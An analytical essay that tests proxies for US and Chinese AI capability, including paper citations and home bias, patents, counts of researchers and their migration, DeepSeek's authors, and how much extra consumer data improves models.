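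The correction also treats all excess home citations as undeserved. Some evidence supports this, since Qiu and colleagues found that in countries with a strong home bias, home citations are less likely than foreign ones to be on the same topic as the paper they cite. But foreign citations are biased in the other direction. *Who Stands on the Shoulders of Chinese (Scientific) Giants* (Qiu, Steinwender and Azoulay, 2022) reports that, in the raw data for chemistry, Chinese articles received only half as many American citations as articles from other countries. It still finds a shortfall of 28% after controlling for the quality of the research. Raw counts therefore probably overstate the quality of Chinese science, and adjusted counts probably understate it.

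For AI, the closest evidence is the earlier CSET brief, which found that highly cited Chinese AI papers get 35% of their citations from abroad and 65% from China. The number from abroad is growing but is still lower than for American papers. If China writes about 30% of the world's AI papers, its home bias in AI is around 35 points (65 minus 30), a little below the figure for all science. Reducing China's 20.6% share of AI citations by 35% leaves 13.4%, and reducing America's 12.6% share by its home bias of 15.9% leaves 10.6%. This estimate is rough because it combines different years and samples, but it suggests that home bias explains much, though not all, of China's lead over the United States in AI citations.

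### Papers with authors in both countries

Many of the papers in these comparisons have both American and Chinese authors. CSET found that US-China collaborations made up 28% of America's top-10% AI papers in 2021 and about 17% of China's. Since both percentages describe the same joint papers, China must have had about 1.6 times as many top-10% papers as the United States (28 divided by 17). Excluding the joint papers raises the ratio to about 1.9, because they make up a larger share of the American total. CSET also found that much of China's gain on the United States came from papers with no foreign co-authors.

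Chinese papers with foreign co-authors receive far more citations. Across all fields from 2010 to 2022, 33% of them reached the top 10% by citations, against 10% of China's other papers. Average papers would reach it 10% of the time, so China's purely domestic research attracts about as many citations as the world norm. *China and the US produce more impactful AI research when collaborating together* (*Scientific Reports*, 2024) finds a similar pattern in AI for collaborations between the two countries.

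Papers with foreign co-authors may be cited more even if collaboration doesn't improve the research. Strong researchers find foreign partners more easily, and a joint paper has a home audience in two countries to cite it.

### The 2019 forecast

In *China May Overtake US in AI Research* (2019), Cady and Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI used citations to rank over two million AI papers published through 2018. America's share of the top 10% had fallen from 47% in 1982 to 29% in 2018, while China's had risen to 26.5%. They fitted straight lines to the last five years of data and extended them to forecast that China would pass the United States in the top 50% of papers in 2019, the top 10% in early 2020 and the top 1% in 2025.

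Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who had set up Microsoft's and Google's research outposts in China, told MIT Technology Review that there was momentum but that "the time horizon is farther out". Most later counts suggest a shorter one.

| Cutoff | Forecast | Later count | When China passed the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 2020 | CSET, updated analysis | 2016 |
| Top 10% | 2020 | Poleg | by 2022 |
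| Top 5% | none | CSET, earlier brief | level in 2019 |
| Top 1% | 2025 | Murdick and colleagues | 2018 |
| Top 100 | none | Stanford HAI | still behind in 2024 |

Nobody seems to have recounted the top 50%, but a country ahead in the top 10% and in total volume was almost certainly ahead there too. Hung, using fractional counting, also found that China has recently taken the lead in high-impact AI papers. So the forecast got the direction right, but most of its dates were too late. The error came mainly from the starting point, because China was still behind in the Allen Institute's data for 2018 but already ahead in CSET's.

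The 2025 date for the top 1% is hard to test directly because papers from 2025 have had little time to collect citations. A three-year wait like Poleg's would delay the test until 2028.

Extending a straight line was still risky. Using decades of paper counts, Ish, Lohn and Curriden (2019) found in *A Quantitative History of A.I. Research in the United States and China* that China's output grew by about 34% a year until it matched America's around 2008, then by about 8% a year. A forecast that extended the earlier trend would have been far too high. Cady and Etzioni avoided this problem because the crossing they predicted was close or had already happened.

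By most of these counts, China took the lead in highly cited papers between 2016 and 2020, but no Chinese model led Epoch AI's index from 2023 to 2025, and in December 2026 the best one was still about three months behind. Chinese models have caught up a great deal, and Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes the American lead as nearly erased, with the two countries' models trading first place several times since early 2025. But if a lead in highly cited papers does produce a lead in models, CSET's date of 2016 implies a delay of more than ten years, which is longer than the transformer has existed.

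### Patents

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights to an invention in return for publishing it, so analysts often use patents to measure applied research. Stanford HAI counted 131,121 AI patents granted worldwide in 2024, of which China had 74.2%, the United States 12.1% and Europe 3%. The American share peaked at 42.8% in 2015.

As with papers, the total depends on what counts as AI. Fang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Patents in the United States and China*, tested the classifier behind the US patent office's AI dataset. Only 40.5% of the patents it labelled as AI were correctly labelled, and it found only 37.5% of all AI patents. They trained a model that scored 97.0% and 91.3% on the same measures, and used it to count 183,302 AI patents granted by China's patent office in 2023 and 48,197 granted by America's. The Chinese figure is well above Stanford HAI's worldwide total for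 the following year.

Fang and colleagues also found that AI made up 20.5% of all patents in China and 21.2% in the United States. China's lead in AI patents therefore reflects its lead in patents overall, which is also about four to one.

Patents per head are no better a guide to which countries build notable models. South Korea led in 2024 with 14.3 AI patents per 100,000 people, which fits its third place in notable models, but Luxembourg came second with 12.3 and isn't on the list of model-building countries. Stanford HAI's examples of AI patents are a system for sharing computing resources among online services, a tool that maps natural hazards and a headset display, none of which is a method for training a frontier model.

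Analysts correct patent counts for quality with forward citations, the references that later patents make to an earlier one. American patents received 51.9% of all forward citations to AI patents granted from 2010 to 2024, and Chinese patents received 29.8%. By Fang and colleagues' count, the two countries' patent offices granted almost the same number of AI patents between 2010 and 2023, about 660,000 in the United States and 652,000 in China. On those numbers, the average American patent receives about 1.7 times as many citations as the average Chinese one. Using the shares of grants instead, 12.1% for the United States and 74.2% for China, gives a ratio of about 11, but those shares cover 2024 alone.

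Some of that remaining advantage comes from timing. Most AI patents receive their first citation within two or three years, but Chinese ones tend to take longer, so a country whose patents are mostly recent will look weaker than it is. Even so, Stanford HAI estimates that 44% of Chinese AI patents receive no citations in the ten years it tracks, compared with 19% of American ones. Home bias also affects these figures, and Stanford HAI warns that the link between forward citations and technological impact is disputed.

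### Which country's inventors cite the other more?

Two Stanford centres published findings in the same year that appear to conflict. Stanford HAI reports that American filings often cite Chinese patents, while Chinese filings cite American patents far less. *China Leads the World in AI Patents, but Still Learns More from America*, Stanford SCCEI's summary of work by Fang and colleagues, reports that Chinese AI inventors rely more heavily on American patents than American inventors do on Chinese ones.

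Both can be right, because Stanford HAI describes the raw number of citations that cross the border, and Fang and colleagues calculate a rate. For Chinese patents, the rate is

(citations to US patents ÷ number of US patents) ÷ (citations to Chinese patents ÷ number of Chinese patents)

The rate for American patents is calculated the same way, with the two countries swapped. A value of 1 means that inventors cite a foreign patent as readily as a domestic one.

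An invented example shows how the two results fit together. Suppose American patents make 10,000 citations to American patents and 600 to Chinese ones, while Chinese patents make 1,000 citations to Chinese patents and 300 to American ones. The American patents make twice as many cross-border citations. But given the 7.7 million American and 5.4 million Chinese patents in Fang and colleagues' data, the Chinese rate is 0.21 and the American rate is 0.09. The order reverses because the American patents in the example cite so many other American patents that 600 is a small part of their total. Real American patents plausibly do make more citations overall, since applicants in the United States must disclose the earlier work they know of.

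The rate is the better measure of dependence. It can still reflect national citing habits, but Fang and colleagues largely avoid this problem in a second comparison, between each country's AI patents and its other patents. Chinese AI patents cite American patents more intensively than other Chinese patents do, while American AI patents cite Chinese patents less intensively than other American patents do. Both countries' rates have risen since about 2005, which Fang and colleagues take as evidence against decoupling.

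### Rewards for filing, publishing and citing

An indicator becomes less reliable when people are paid to raise it. James Lewis, writing for the policy institute CEPA, argues that China rewards inventors for the number of patents they submit rather than what the patents earn, and that Chinese researchers cite one another to raise their citation counts. He gives no data for either claim, but the growth in filing fits the first. According to CSET, applications at China's patent office, 90% of them domestic, rose by 500% between 2009 and 2019, while applications at the American office rose by 35%. CSET adds that the quality of Chinese patents may be improving.

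Fang and colleagues estimated what AI patents are worth to investors by measuring how far a company's share price moved, relative to the market, around the day it received a patent. AI patents were worth more than other patents in both China and the United States, though the average Chinese patent was worth less than the average American one. This is good evidence that listed Chinese companies are not filing AI patents merely to collect subsidies. The evidence does not cover universities, which have no share price and hold many of China's AI patents, although Stanford SCCEI's summary extends the result to them.

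Fang and colleagues used citations to assess AI patents held by universities and state-owned companies. When private Chinese firms cite AI patents, 53% of the citations go to the state sector, including universities, and 47% go to other private firms. They read this as a sign that state-sector patents contain useful knowledge. But the figures aren't adjusted for how many patents each group owns. If the state sector owns well over half, private firms are citing its patents less than its share would predict.

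The same worry applies to papers. Hung notes that China's national AI strategy made academic output a priority. Qiu and colleagues suggest that some of China's home bias may come from researchers citing senior figures who influence grants and promotions, but did not test this.

Citation percentiles don't correct for researchers favoring work from their own country. The top 10% has a fixed number of places, so if researchers in one country cite each other out of loyalty or for advantage, their papers push other countries' papers out of it. Counting only foreign citations would solve that problem, but it would put Chinese papers at a disadvantage, because Qiu and colleagues found that American chemists are reluctant to cite them.

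## Do counts of researchers say more than counts of papers?

By counting researchers instead of papers, analysts can track people who move abroad. But they must first decide which country each researcher belongs to, and their choice can reverse the ranking of countries.

Analysts can assign researchers to countries by where they work, where they trained, or their nationality, and these often differ. Stanford HAI found that 67% of the people who earned master's degrees in AI software fields at American universities in 2024, and 55% of those who earned PhDs, were not US residents. Few databases record nationality, so analysts usually substitute the country of a researcher's first degree.

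*Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025), a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, covers 675 researchers who had papers accepted in 2019 at NeurIPS, one of the most selective AI conferences. Of the 675, 29% earned their first degree in China, 20% in the United States and 17% in Europe, but 59% worked in the United States, 11% in China and 10% in Europe.

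Where researchers work is the best guide to which country can build strong models, because a laboratory can use only the people who work for it. But employees of multinational companies can be hard to assign to one country. For example, a researcher in the American office of Tencent, a Chinese company, could be counted for either the United States or China.

### NeurIPS authors from 2019 to 2025

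The sample of 675 authors comes from the Global AI Talent Tracker, which the Paulson Institute's think tank, MacroPolo, started in 2020. According to *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, MacroPolo's staff drew a random sample of accepted papers and looked up each author's degrees and employer on LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages. They covered 175 papers for 2019 and 186 papers, with 867 authors, for 2022. They put the margin of error at 7%, about what a random sample of 186 papers would give. This is rightly more cautious than treating the 867 authors as independent, since co-authors often share an employer.

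MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023) shows a large change between 2019 and 2022. The share of authors with a first degree from China rose to 47%. The share working in China rose to 28%, while the share working in the United States fell to 42%. The share working outside their home country fell by 13 percentage points, also to 42%.

The Economist has since analysed the 2025 conference, and City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race* reports its main figures.

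| NeurIPS | Authors who started out in China | Authors working in China | Share of the Chinese-trained who work in China |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 29% | 11% | 37% |
| 2022 | 47% | 28% | up to 60%* |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% | nearly 70% |

*Worked out as 28 divided by 47, which assumes that everyone working in China also took a first degree there.

Most of China's recent gain in this table comes from researchers staying in the country. Between 2022 and 2025, the share of authors who started out in China barely grew, but the share working there rose by nine percentage points.

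China does less well in the most elite work at NeurIPS. MacroPolo (2019) found that Chinese-born researchers did about 9% of that work in 2018, but about 25% of the tier below. In 2022 the United States was still by far the most common workplace for researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, which is how MacroPolo identifies the elite. MacroPolo's elite figures are hard to compare over time because NeurIPS chose 0.5% of submissions for oral presentation in 2019 and 1.8% in 2022.

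Counting researchers by where they work matched the strength of countries' AI models better than counting all papers did. It put the United States well ahead in 2019 and 2022, when American models were the strongest but China already led in total AI papers. Much of the improvement probably comes from the conference's strict selection, because counting only papers at top conferences also put the United States ahead in 2019.

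The agreement may not last. KrASIA's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics* reports that Tsinghua University was the most common affiliation among authors at NeurIPS 2025, ahead of Google, in AI World's analysis of every accepted paper. If the American share has kept falling since 2022, China is now about level or ahead in this count too, while its best model is still about three months behind.

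### Did Chinese researchers leave the United States?

The 2019 sample included exactly 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions. Sheehan, who helped build the original tracker, and Zhuang found that 87 of them were still at American institutions in 2025, ten were in China and three were elsewhere. CSET's *Voices of Innovation* reports that 87% of a broader group, leading AI researchers in the United States who were born or educated abroad, were still in the country in September 2022.

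Older studies found that about 90% of Chinese students who came to the United States for a PhD stayed long term, so six years of political tension seem to have changed little for those already settled. The sample cannot show whether younger researchers still come. Sheehan and Zhuang think fewer do, and the table above supports their view.

The ten who left include Yang Zhilin, who earned his PhD at Carnegie Mellon University and founded Moonshot in 2023. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro is now the strongest Chinese model. In a head count, his return is the loss of one researcher in a hundred, so a total can reveal little when a few people matter so much. Another of the ten also founded a company, two took senior posts at large technology firms and five became professors at leading Chinese universities.

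### The 89% fall in arrivals

The 2026 AI Index contains a much more alarming figure. Stanford HAI told the public that the number of AI scholars moving to the United States had dropped 89% since 2017, and 80% in the last year alone. The report itself measures something else, net flow:

net flow = people who arrive − people who leave

American net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and fell to 26.0 in 2025. An 89% fall since 2017 implies a net flow of about 236 that year, which could mean, for example, that 1,000 people arrived and 764 left. If arrivals stayed at 1,000 and departures rose to 974, net flow would fall by 89% to 26, even though as many people were moving to the United States as before. The real decline could come from fewer arrivals, more departures or both. Measuring from 2017 also leaves out the rise to the 2022 peak, from which the fall is 92%.

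The United States is still gaining researchers. Its net flow of 26.0 in 2025 was the largest of any country Stanford HAI charted, ahead of the United Kingdom at 5.2, while India lost 16.9. These are 12-month rolling averages, so they are probably monthly figures, which would put the American gain at about 300 people a year. Stanford HAI also counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. Even at the 2022 peak, migration would have added less than 2% a year to that total, so a few poor years would change it slowly.

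The data come from Zeki, a company that sells information about technical talent and announced the trend in *US Sets Off Major Global Shift of Top AI Talent* (2025). Zeki identifies people by what they have produced, such as papers, datasets and models. Its database covers around 800,000 people in 115 countries, not including China, according to Tech.co's *US Is Starting to Suffer AI Talent Brain Drain* (2025).

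That omission means that Zeki's data cannot rank the United States against China. Stanford HAI's statement that the United States has the most AI researchers "by far" is true only of the countries in the database. City AM cites Digital Science for nearly the opposite claim, that China has more active AI researchers than the United States, Britain and Europe combined. Zeki's count of 220,520 Americans is not comparable with the 30,000 active researchers that Digital Science counted in China, because Zeki plainly uses a much broader definition. Its total for Germany alone is 48,520.

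Leaving out China also weakens the migration figures. The Paulson Institute found that 38% of the top AI researchers at American organisations in 2022 had Chinese degrees, so a database that does not identify people in China probably misses many moves between the two countries. BCG, a consulting firm that tracks 221 million degree-holders worldwide, also concludes that the United States is no longer extending its lead in AI talent. This supports the direction of Zeki's trend but not the 89% figure.

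### The authors of DeepSeek's papers

Another approach is to trace where a successful laboratory's researchers came from. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, a joint project of the Hoover Institution and Stanford HAI, Zegart and Johnston (2025) searched OpenAlex for the careers of the 223 people who wrote DeepSeek's first five papers. They found past or present institutions for 201. Of these, 111 (55%) had no recorded study or work outside China, and 49 (24%) had spent time at an American institution, most of them for a single year.

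An update by the Hoover Institution (2026) added two more papers, including the one for DeepSeek V4, and brought the pool to 356 authors. Of the 271 with known institutions, 145 (53.5%) had spent their entire careers in China. The share of all 356 could be anywhere from 41%, if none of the other 85 had done so, to 65%, if all of them had.

The true share is probably above 53.5%. In the first study, the authors without known institutions had published very little, so most were probably young and had had less time to go abroad. OpenAlex also seems to confuse some authors with other people of the same name. It lists Boston Children's Hospital and the American arm of Otsuka, a drug company, as current workplaces of DeepSeek authors. Mistakes like these would make people who never left China appear to have worked abroad.

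Still, Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech* goes too far in describing DeepSeek's team as "entirely educated in China". Zegart and Johnston identified 31 people who had worked on all five DeepSeek papers in their study, and half of the 28 with known institutions had spent part of their careers abroad. They also found that the researchers with American experience were among the most cited.

The Hoover studies show that a Chinese company can staff a near-frontier laboratory largely with people trained at home. They can't show that this training made DeepSeek succeed, because the Hoover researchers chose the company after it had succeeded and did not examine Chinese laboratories that had failed. Also, not all of DeepSeek's listed authors are researchers. The DeepSeek V3 paper lists 197 people, including 30 who worked on data annotation and 17 who worked on business and compliance.

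Zegart and Johnston also conclude that the United States fails to keep the Chinese researchers it trains, and the update reports that 70.3% of DeepSeek's internationally mobile authors ended up in China. But everyone in the sample had contributed to a Chinese company's papers, so most of them would be in China even if most Chinese researchers trained in the United States stayed there. Sheehan and Zhuang's sample is better for this question because it starts with people who were working in the United States. Of those, 87% stayed.

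The comparison with OpenAI has a similar flaw. Zegart and Johnston argue that DeepSeek's 31 core contributors were more consistently cited than the 265 people credited on OpenAI's o1 system card, which describes an early reasoning model. The median was 501 citations for DeepSeek's core group and 338 for OpenAI's list. But this compares DeepSeek's most involved people with everyone on OpenAI's list. The median for DeepSeek's full list was 249. A year later it was 681, partly because other researchers were citing DeepSeek's 2025 papers. An author's citations can therefore result from building a strong model as well as indicate the ability to build one.

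### Large pools and small teams

Small teams can build frontier models, which is a good reason to doubt national researcher totals as a measure of AI capability. The DeepSeek V3 paper has 197 authors, a number equal to less than 1% of the active AI researchers that Digital Science counts in China. A country could double its total without adding anyone who can train a frontier model. According to the White House's *AI Talent Report* (2025), the number of AI-relevant bachelor's and PhD graduates was growing faster in China than in the United States, but the United States still had more of the top researchers and led in frontier models.

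However, a large pool of researchers lets new laboratories recruit quickly. DeepSeek and Moonshot were both founded in 2023, and DeepSeek's list of authors grew by 133 people in the year to June 2026, while its core group stayed at 31. A company would struggle to hire that quickly in a country with few trained researchers, especially while several rivals were also recruiting. The size of the pool may therefore better explain why China has many strong laboratories than how good its best one is.

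If researcher numbers predict how many models a country builds, countries with more researchers should have built more models. The table lists Zeki's researcher counts for 2025 alongside that year's notable models.

| Country | AI authors and inventors | Per 100,000 people | Notable models, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 220,520 | 65 | 50 |
| India | 50,460 | about 3* | none listed |
| Germany | 48,520 | 58 | none listed |
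| United Kingdom | 34,370 | 50 | 1 |
| Canada | 31,450 | 76 | 1 |
| France | 18,820 | 27 | 1 |
| Switzerland | 9,980 | 110 | none listed |
| Singapore | 6,610 | 110 | none listed |
| South Korea | 5,960 | about 12* | 5 |

*Worked out from population.

The United States leads both columns of totals, but the rankings below it don't match. Switzerland and Singapore have the most researchers per person, yet neither is among the seven places on Stanford HAI's list. The list covers only selected places, so a country missing from it may still have built notable models. But Stanford HAI counts only two notable models from Europe in 2025. If its Europe includes the United Kingdom, the French and British models would account for both, leaving none for Switzerland. South Korea, with fewer researchers than Singapore and about a tenth as many per person, produced five notable models.

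Zeki probably undercounts some countries. It lists only 6,280 people in Japan, fewer than in Singapore, which has about a twentieth of Japan's population. Undercounting may also mean that South Korea's real total is several times higher than its count, but better coverage would not help explain the figures for Switzerland, India or Germany.

Switzerland's 9,980 researchers could fill 50 teams as large as the author list of DeepSeek V3, so it must lack something other than people, such as money, computing power or companies that want to build such models. Many of these researchers work for foreign firms. A researcher in Google's Zurich office adds to Switzerland's total, but the Gemini models that the office helps to build count as American.

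## How much does each extra unit of consumer data add?

A large population produces many search, shopping and click records that companies can use to train AI. How much this helps depends on how quickly the gain from each additional user shrinks. In 2018 the economist Christopher Balding argued in Bloomberg View's *Is China Destined to Dominate Tech?* that China's size would give it a significant advantage only if each additional user added as much as the first. That condition is too strict, because later users could each add less and still add a lot in total.

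### The learning curve

A learning curve shows how a model's error falls as the model trains on more data. It usually has the form

error = a·n^(−b) + c

Here n is the number of examples, such as clicks, purchases or labelled photographs. The floor, c, is the error that would remain with unlimited data, for instance because people sometimes click by accident. The rest, a·n^(−b), is the reducible error. Its size depends on a, which is larger for harder tasks, and b sets how fast it shrinks as n grows.

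Multiplying the data by k multiplies the reducible error by k^(−b). With b = 0.2, doubling the data cuts the reducible error by 13%, since 2^(−0.2) ≈ 0.87. Quadrupling the number of users cuts it by 24% if each user supplies the same amount of data. Halving the reducible error takes 32 times as much data.

A floor, meaning error that more data can't remove, makes the gain even smaller. Suppose a shop's model makes the wrong prediction 10% of the time. With no floor, four times the data would cut the error rate to 7.6%. If six of the ten percentage points are floor, only the other four can shrink, and the error rate falls to 6 + 4 × 0.76 = 9.0%, a tenth lower than before.

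*Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) gives one reason for the power law, which is that some situations are much rarer than others. Suppose the k-th most common situation a model must handle has a probability proportional to k^−(1+β). A set of n examples probably includes every situation with a probability above about 1/n, or roughly the n^(1/(1+β)) most common ones. The remaining situations make up a share of future cases proportional to n^(−β/(1+β)), so b = β/(1+β). With β = 0.25, b is 0.2. Most new examples repeat situations the model has already been trained on, and the longer the tail of rare situations, the more data it takes to improve the model.

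Theorists had predicted exponents of 0.5 or 1. *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically* (2017) reports power laws in every field tested, but the exponents varied by task and had to be measured. *Investigating classification learning curves for automatically generated and labelled plant images* (2022) gives about 0.6 for plant photographs and cites 0.35 for ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021), a review, cites exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 from fits that included a floor.

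| Exponent b | Where it comes from | Cut in reducible error from doubling the data | Cut from quadrupling it | Data needed to halve it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | worked example | 13% | 24% | 32 times |
| 0.3 | fit with a floor, lower value | 19% | 34% | 10 times |
| 0.35 | ImageNet | 22% | 38% | 7 times |
| 0.6 | plant photographs | 34% | 56% | 3 times |
| 0.7 | fit with a floor, higher value | 38% | 62% | 2.7 times |

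Differences in method account for some of this spread. Leaving out the floor makes the flattening of the curve near it look like a smaller exponent. Label quality may also matter, since about 5% of the labels in early versions of ImageNet were wrong, while software generated and labelled the plant images. The plant exponent also comes from only 900 to 9,000 images, so it is weak evidence of what happens at a billion. The power law also fails at the other extreme, where a model has so little data that it mostly guesses. *Generalization bounds for deep learning* (2020) reports power laws for all but a few of 14 neural network designs.

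### More people

Amazon's sales forecasts are a well-known case of flat returns. *The Impact of Big Data on Firm Performance* (Bajari, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2019) uses the company's sales data to compare the effect of having more products (N) with that of having a longer sales history for each product (T). In theory, the relative forecast error should shrink in proportion to 1/√N + 1/√T. Longer histories did improve the forecasts, but extra products did almost nothing.

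The formula suggests why. With a million products and 100 weeks of sales, the sum is 0.001 + 0.1. Four times as many products would reduce it by half a percent, while four times as much history would nearly halve it. This example is about products rather than people, but the arithmetic is the same for a company with hundreds of millions of users and a short record of each.

Search engines offer a more direct test, because each person's clicks can improve results for the next person who types the same words. For *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?*, Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues (2025) worked with Cliqz, a small search engine in Munich. In April 2020, Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results for 5,000 queries at 12 levels of data, from 0.1% of its click records to all of them. More than 560 people then rated the results for 493 of the queries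 without knowing which search engine had produced them.

For popular queries, search quality stopped rising at about 20% of Cliqz's data and was similar to Google's. For rare queries, it was still rising with all of the data and was well below Google's. Rare queries made up 74% of the traffic, so more data would have helped most searches. The experiment could only remove data, so it is unknown whether adding more would have closed the gap with Google.

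Which queries count as rare depends on how many people use the engine. Queries in Cliqz's two rarest groups came up about once a week. An engine with a hundred times as many users would see many of them often enough to answer them well. Google's results were only slightly worse for rare queries than for popular ones. But even on Microsoft's Bing, a far larger engine than Cliqz, more than 38% of searches in a sample from 2021 and 2022 were for queries that people had entered fewer than 100 times.

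That figure comes from *Sources of Market Power in Web Search* (Allcott, Castillo and colleagues, 2026), which estimated the returns to data for a company of Bing's size. The study followed 43,991 queries that Bing had not recorded in the previous year and measured how often users clicked the top result as searches accumulated. To exclude other causes, such as fading interest in a news story, it used only the differences in clicks caused by Bing changing its top result.

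The click-through rate rose by about half a percentage point with each doubling of the number of searches. Allcott and colleagues estimate that access to Google's data, which would give Bing about nine times as much data as it has now, would raise Bing's click-through rate from 23.5% to 24.8%. They call this estimate speculative because it extrapolates from new queries to all others. One of them has consulted for Google in litigation, though Microsoft, which supplied the logs, would have gained from a larger estimate.

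The two search studies can be reconciled because they measured different kinds of company. Klein and colleagues measured a small entrant that lacked data on most of what people searched for, while Allcott and colleagues measured an established company that already had billions of searches. Extra users are worth much more to a small entrant than to an established company.

An entrant can also make up part of its data shortage by collecting more data itself. *Trade-Offs in Leveraging External Data Capabilities* (Lei, Chen and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment on 2.3 million users of a Chinese app. One group kept search suggestions drawn partly from China's leading search engine, while the other saw only the app's own. The second group clicked on suggestions 4.6% less often over 108 days. The gap shrank from 8–9% in the first three weeks to about 4% in the last three or four, apparently because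 the app was collecting more data of its own.

In other applications, the gains from more data have no visible ceiling. Junqué de Fortuny, Martens and Provost studied nine prediction tasks, from book reviews to bank transactions, and found that accuracy kept improving up to very large datasets. According to NYU Stern's *In predictive modeling, bigger is better*, they concluded that larger data assets can bring "substantial competitive advantage". Their data recorded fine-grained behaviour, such as the specific items a person bought. Each such behaviour is rare, so a model needs data on a great many people to learn much from it.

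The value of extra data also depends on which users it comes from. *Identifying and Upweighting Power-Niche Users to Mitigate Popularity Bias in Recommendations* (2025) reports an experiment that added different groups of users to a recommender system's training data. Adding the most active of the users with unusual tastes improved recommendations for users on average, including those with mainstream tastes. The researchers had expected data from people with unusual tastes to help similar people at everyone else's expense.

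### More detail about each person

A company can also collect more about the users it already has. *Long-History User Transformers for Real-Time Ad Ranking* (Ovchinnikov, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this at Yandex, a Russian search company, using models that predict whether someone will click on a search advertisement. Each model's score is how much it reduced prediction error compared with Yandex's existing system. A model that read a user's last 100 actions scored 6.3 points, one that read 200 scored 7.3 and one that read 8,000 scored 16.2.

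The last step added nine points but took 40 times the data, or more than five doublings. It therefore added about 1.7 points per doubling, compared with one point for the doubling from 100 to 200 actions. The gain per action fell to about a ninth of what it had been, so returns did diminish, but slowly enough that long histories were still worth collecting. In live tests, a version that needed less computation and could run in time for the advertising auction raised revenue by 2.26% in search advertising and by 0.43% on Yandex's network of partner sites.

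Recommender systems show a similar pattern. Abdou (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data for Recommender Systems*, trained ten combinations of software and algorithm on 11 public datasets, using samples of 100,000 to 100 million interactions. In about three quarters of cases the largest sample gave the best recommendations, and most combinations were still improving at that size. There were exceptions, such as data from the music service Last.fm, where more data brought no convincing improvement. Abdou's sampling method kept each user's share of the data constant, so a larger sample mostly gave the same people longer histories. The result is therefore better evidence for the value of longer histories than for the value of adding users.

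Some predictions need very little data about each person. *Parsimonious data* describes a model that predicts whether a person's politics lean left or right from one Facebook "like" of a political page. Given one person from each side, it would rank them correctly 80% of the time, compared with 85% for an earlier model that used hundreds of likes. The two models used different data, so the comparison is only approximate. *What Data is Really Necessary?* (2025) reports that a recommender can discard a larger share of a long user history than of a short one with little loss in performance, though the share varies a lot between users with histories of similar length.

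The difference probably comes from what the model predicts. A person's politics are stable, and one well-chosen fact reveals most of them, whereas the next advertisement they click on depends on many small, changing interests. The amount of data on each user also matters. Using data from Yahoo's search engine, Schäfer and Sapi (2023) found in *Complementarities in learning from data* that more data on each user made learning across users more efficient. A study that varies only the number of users, with little data on each, may therefore understate the value of scale.

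### Fresher data and other kinds of data

Data also loses value with age. Ovchinnikov and colleagues found that a summary of a user's history lost only 0.38 points of the gain when it was five days out of date. A model that Yandex had trained six months earlier lost 3.4 points, more than three times what the step from 100 to 200 actions had added. Yandex therefore needs a steady flow of new data to maintain its accuracy, and a large archive can't replace it. Lei and colleagues cite similar evidence from an older study by Chiou and Tucker. When Yahoo and Microsoft began to delete individual search records after 90 days, users clicked on search recommendations as often as before.

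Adding a new kind of data can help more than adding more of the same kind. Yandex's researchers first trained a model only on people's responses to advertisements. When they added clicks on ordinary search results, its score rose from 8.5 to 11.0 points.

However, the new data has to be relevant to the task. *Task-specific information outperforms surveillance-style big data in predictive analytics* compares two kinds of data for predicting whether a student's grades will be low, middling or high. Detailed records of the students' behaviour gave an accuracy of 43%, compared with 33% for guessing. Ordinary administrative records of the same students gave 58%. A measure of national data volume would give more weight to the behavioural records because they are far larger.

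### Why language models are different

In most of these studies, the researchers changed the amount of data but kept the model much the same. Developers of language models increase model size, data and computing power together, and the clean power laws for language models depend on this. *The Shape of Learning Curves* notes that researchers find the power law only if they tune the model and adjust its size for each amount of data. The exponent therefore measures the combined effect of more data, a larger model and more computing power. Adding text alone helps less, because a model that is too small for its data has its own limit on how far its error can fall.

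The formula also assumes that new examples are as good as the old ones. That is roughly true of clicks, since next month's clicks look much like this month's. Text varies more, so a developer who has already used the best books, articles and code must turn to copies and poorer pages, and Stanford HAI reports that low-quality text can make a model significantly worse. A billion purchase records would not replace the missing text, because they contain little of the language, reasoning or code that a general-purpose model has to learn.

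Developers can do better by choosing data carefully than by collecting more of it. In theory, if they choose informative examples instead of random ones, a model's error can fall exponentially with the number of examples, not just as a power law. Stanford HAI finds that training on only the most informative parts of a dataset often works better than training on all of it.

Stanford HAI's main example is Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI. Its developers removed duplicates on a large scale, selected text by quality and matched the data to each stage of training. One version, Olmo 3.1 Think 32B, has 32 billion parameters, while xAI's Grok 4 has an estimated 3 trillion. Stanford HAI calls the two models' results comparable on several benchmarks and credits Olmo's performance to pruning, deduplication and curation "alone".

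On AIME 2025, a mathematics contest for American high-school students, Olmo 3 solved 78.1% of the problems and Grok 4 solved 92.7%, so Olmo 3 missed three times as many. This comparison can't isolate the effect of data curation, because the two models also differ in size, training method and computing power. Olmo 3 is still good evidence that a modest amount of well-chosen text can produce a capable model, but it does not show that quality can replace scale in frontier models.

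Developers could also run out of human-written text sometime between 2026 and 2032, according to a projection by Epoch AI. AI generated more than half of new online articles in early 2025, by one estimate that Stanford HAI reports. Synthetic data, which AI systems generate, is the obvious replacement. It works well for small models with narrow jobs and in post-training, the later stage when developers refine a model for particular tasks.

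Synthetic text has not replaced human text in pre-training, the first and largest stage of training. Performance can collapse if synthetic text displaces real text, though keeping some real text in the mix prevents this. Mixing the two can speed up training by five to ten times, but the finished model is no better than one trained on real data. As of its 2026 report, Stanford HAI had found no definitive evidence that synthetic data could make up for a shortage of real data in pre-training.

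Some companies have started to pay for text. Amazon agreed in May 2025 to license *New York Times* content for AI training, and Meta was reportedly in talks with other news organisations by mid-2025. Both were seeking the work of professional writers, which counting a country's internet users doesn't measure.

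## Does a country with more data build stronger models?

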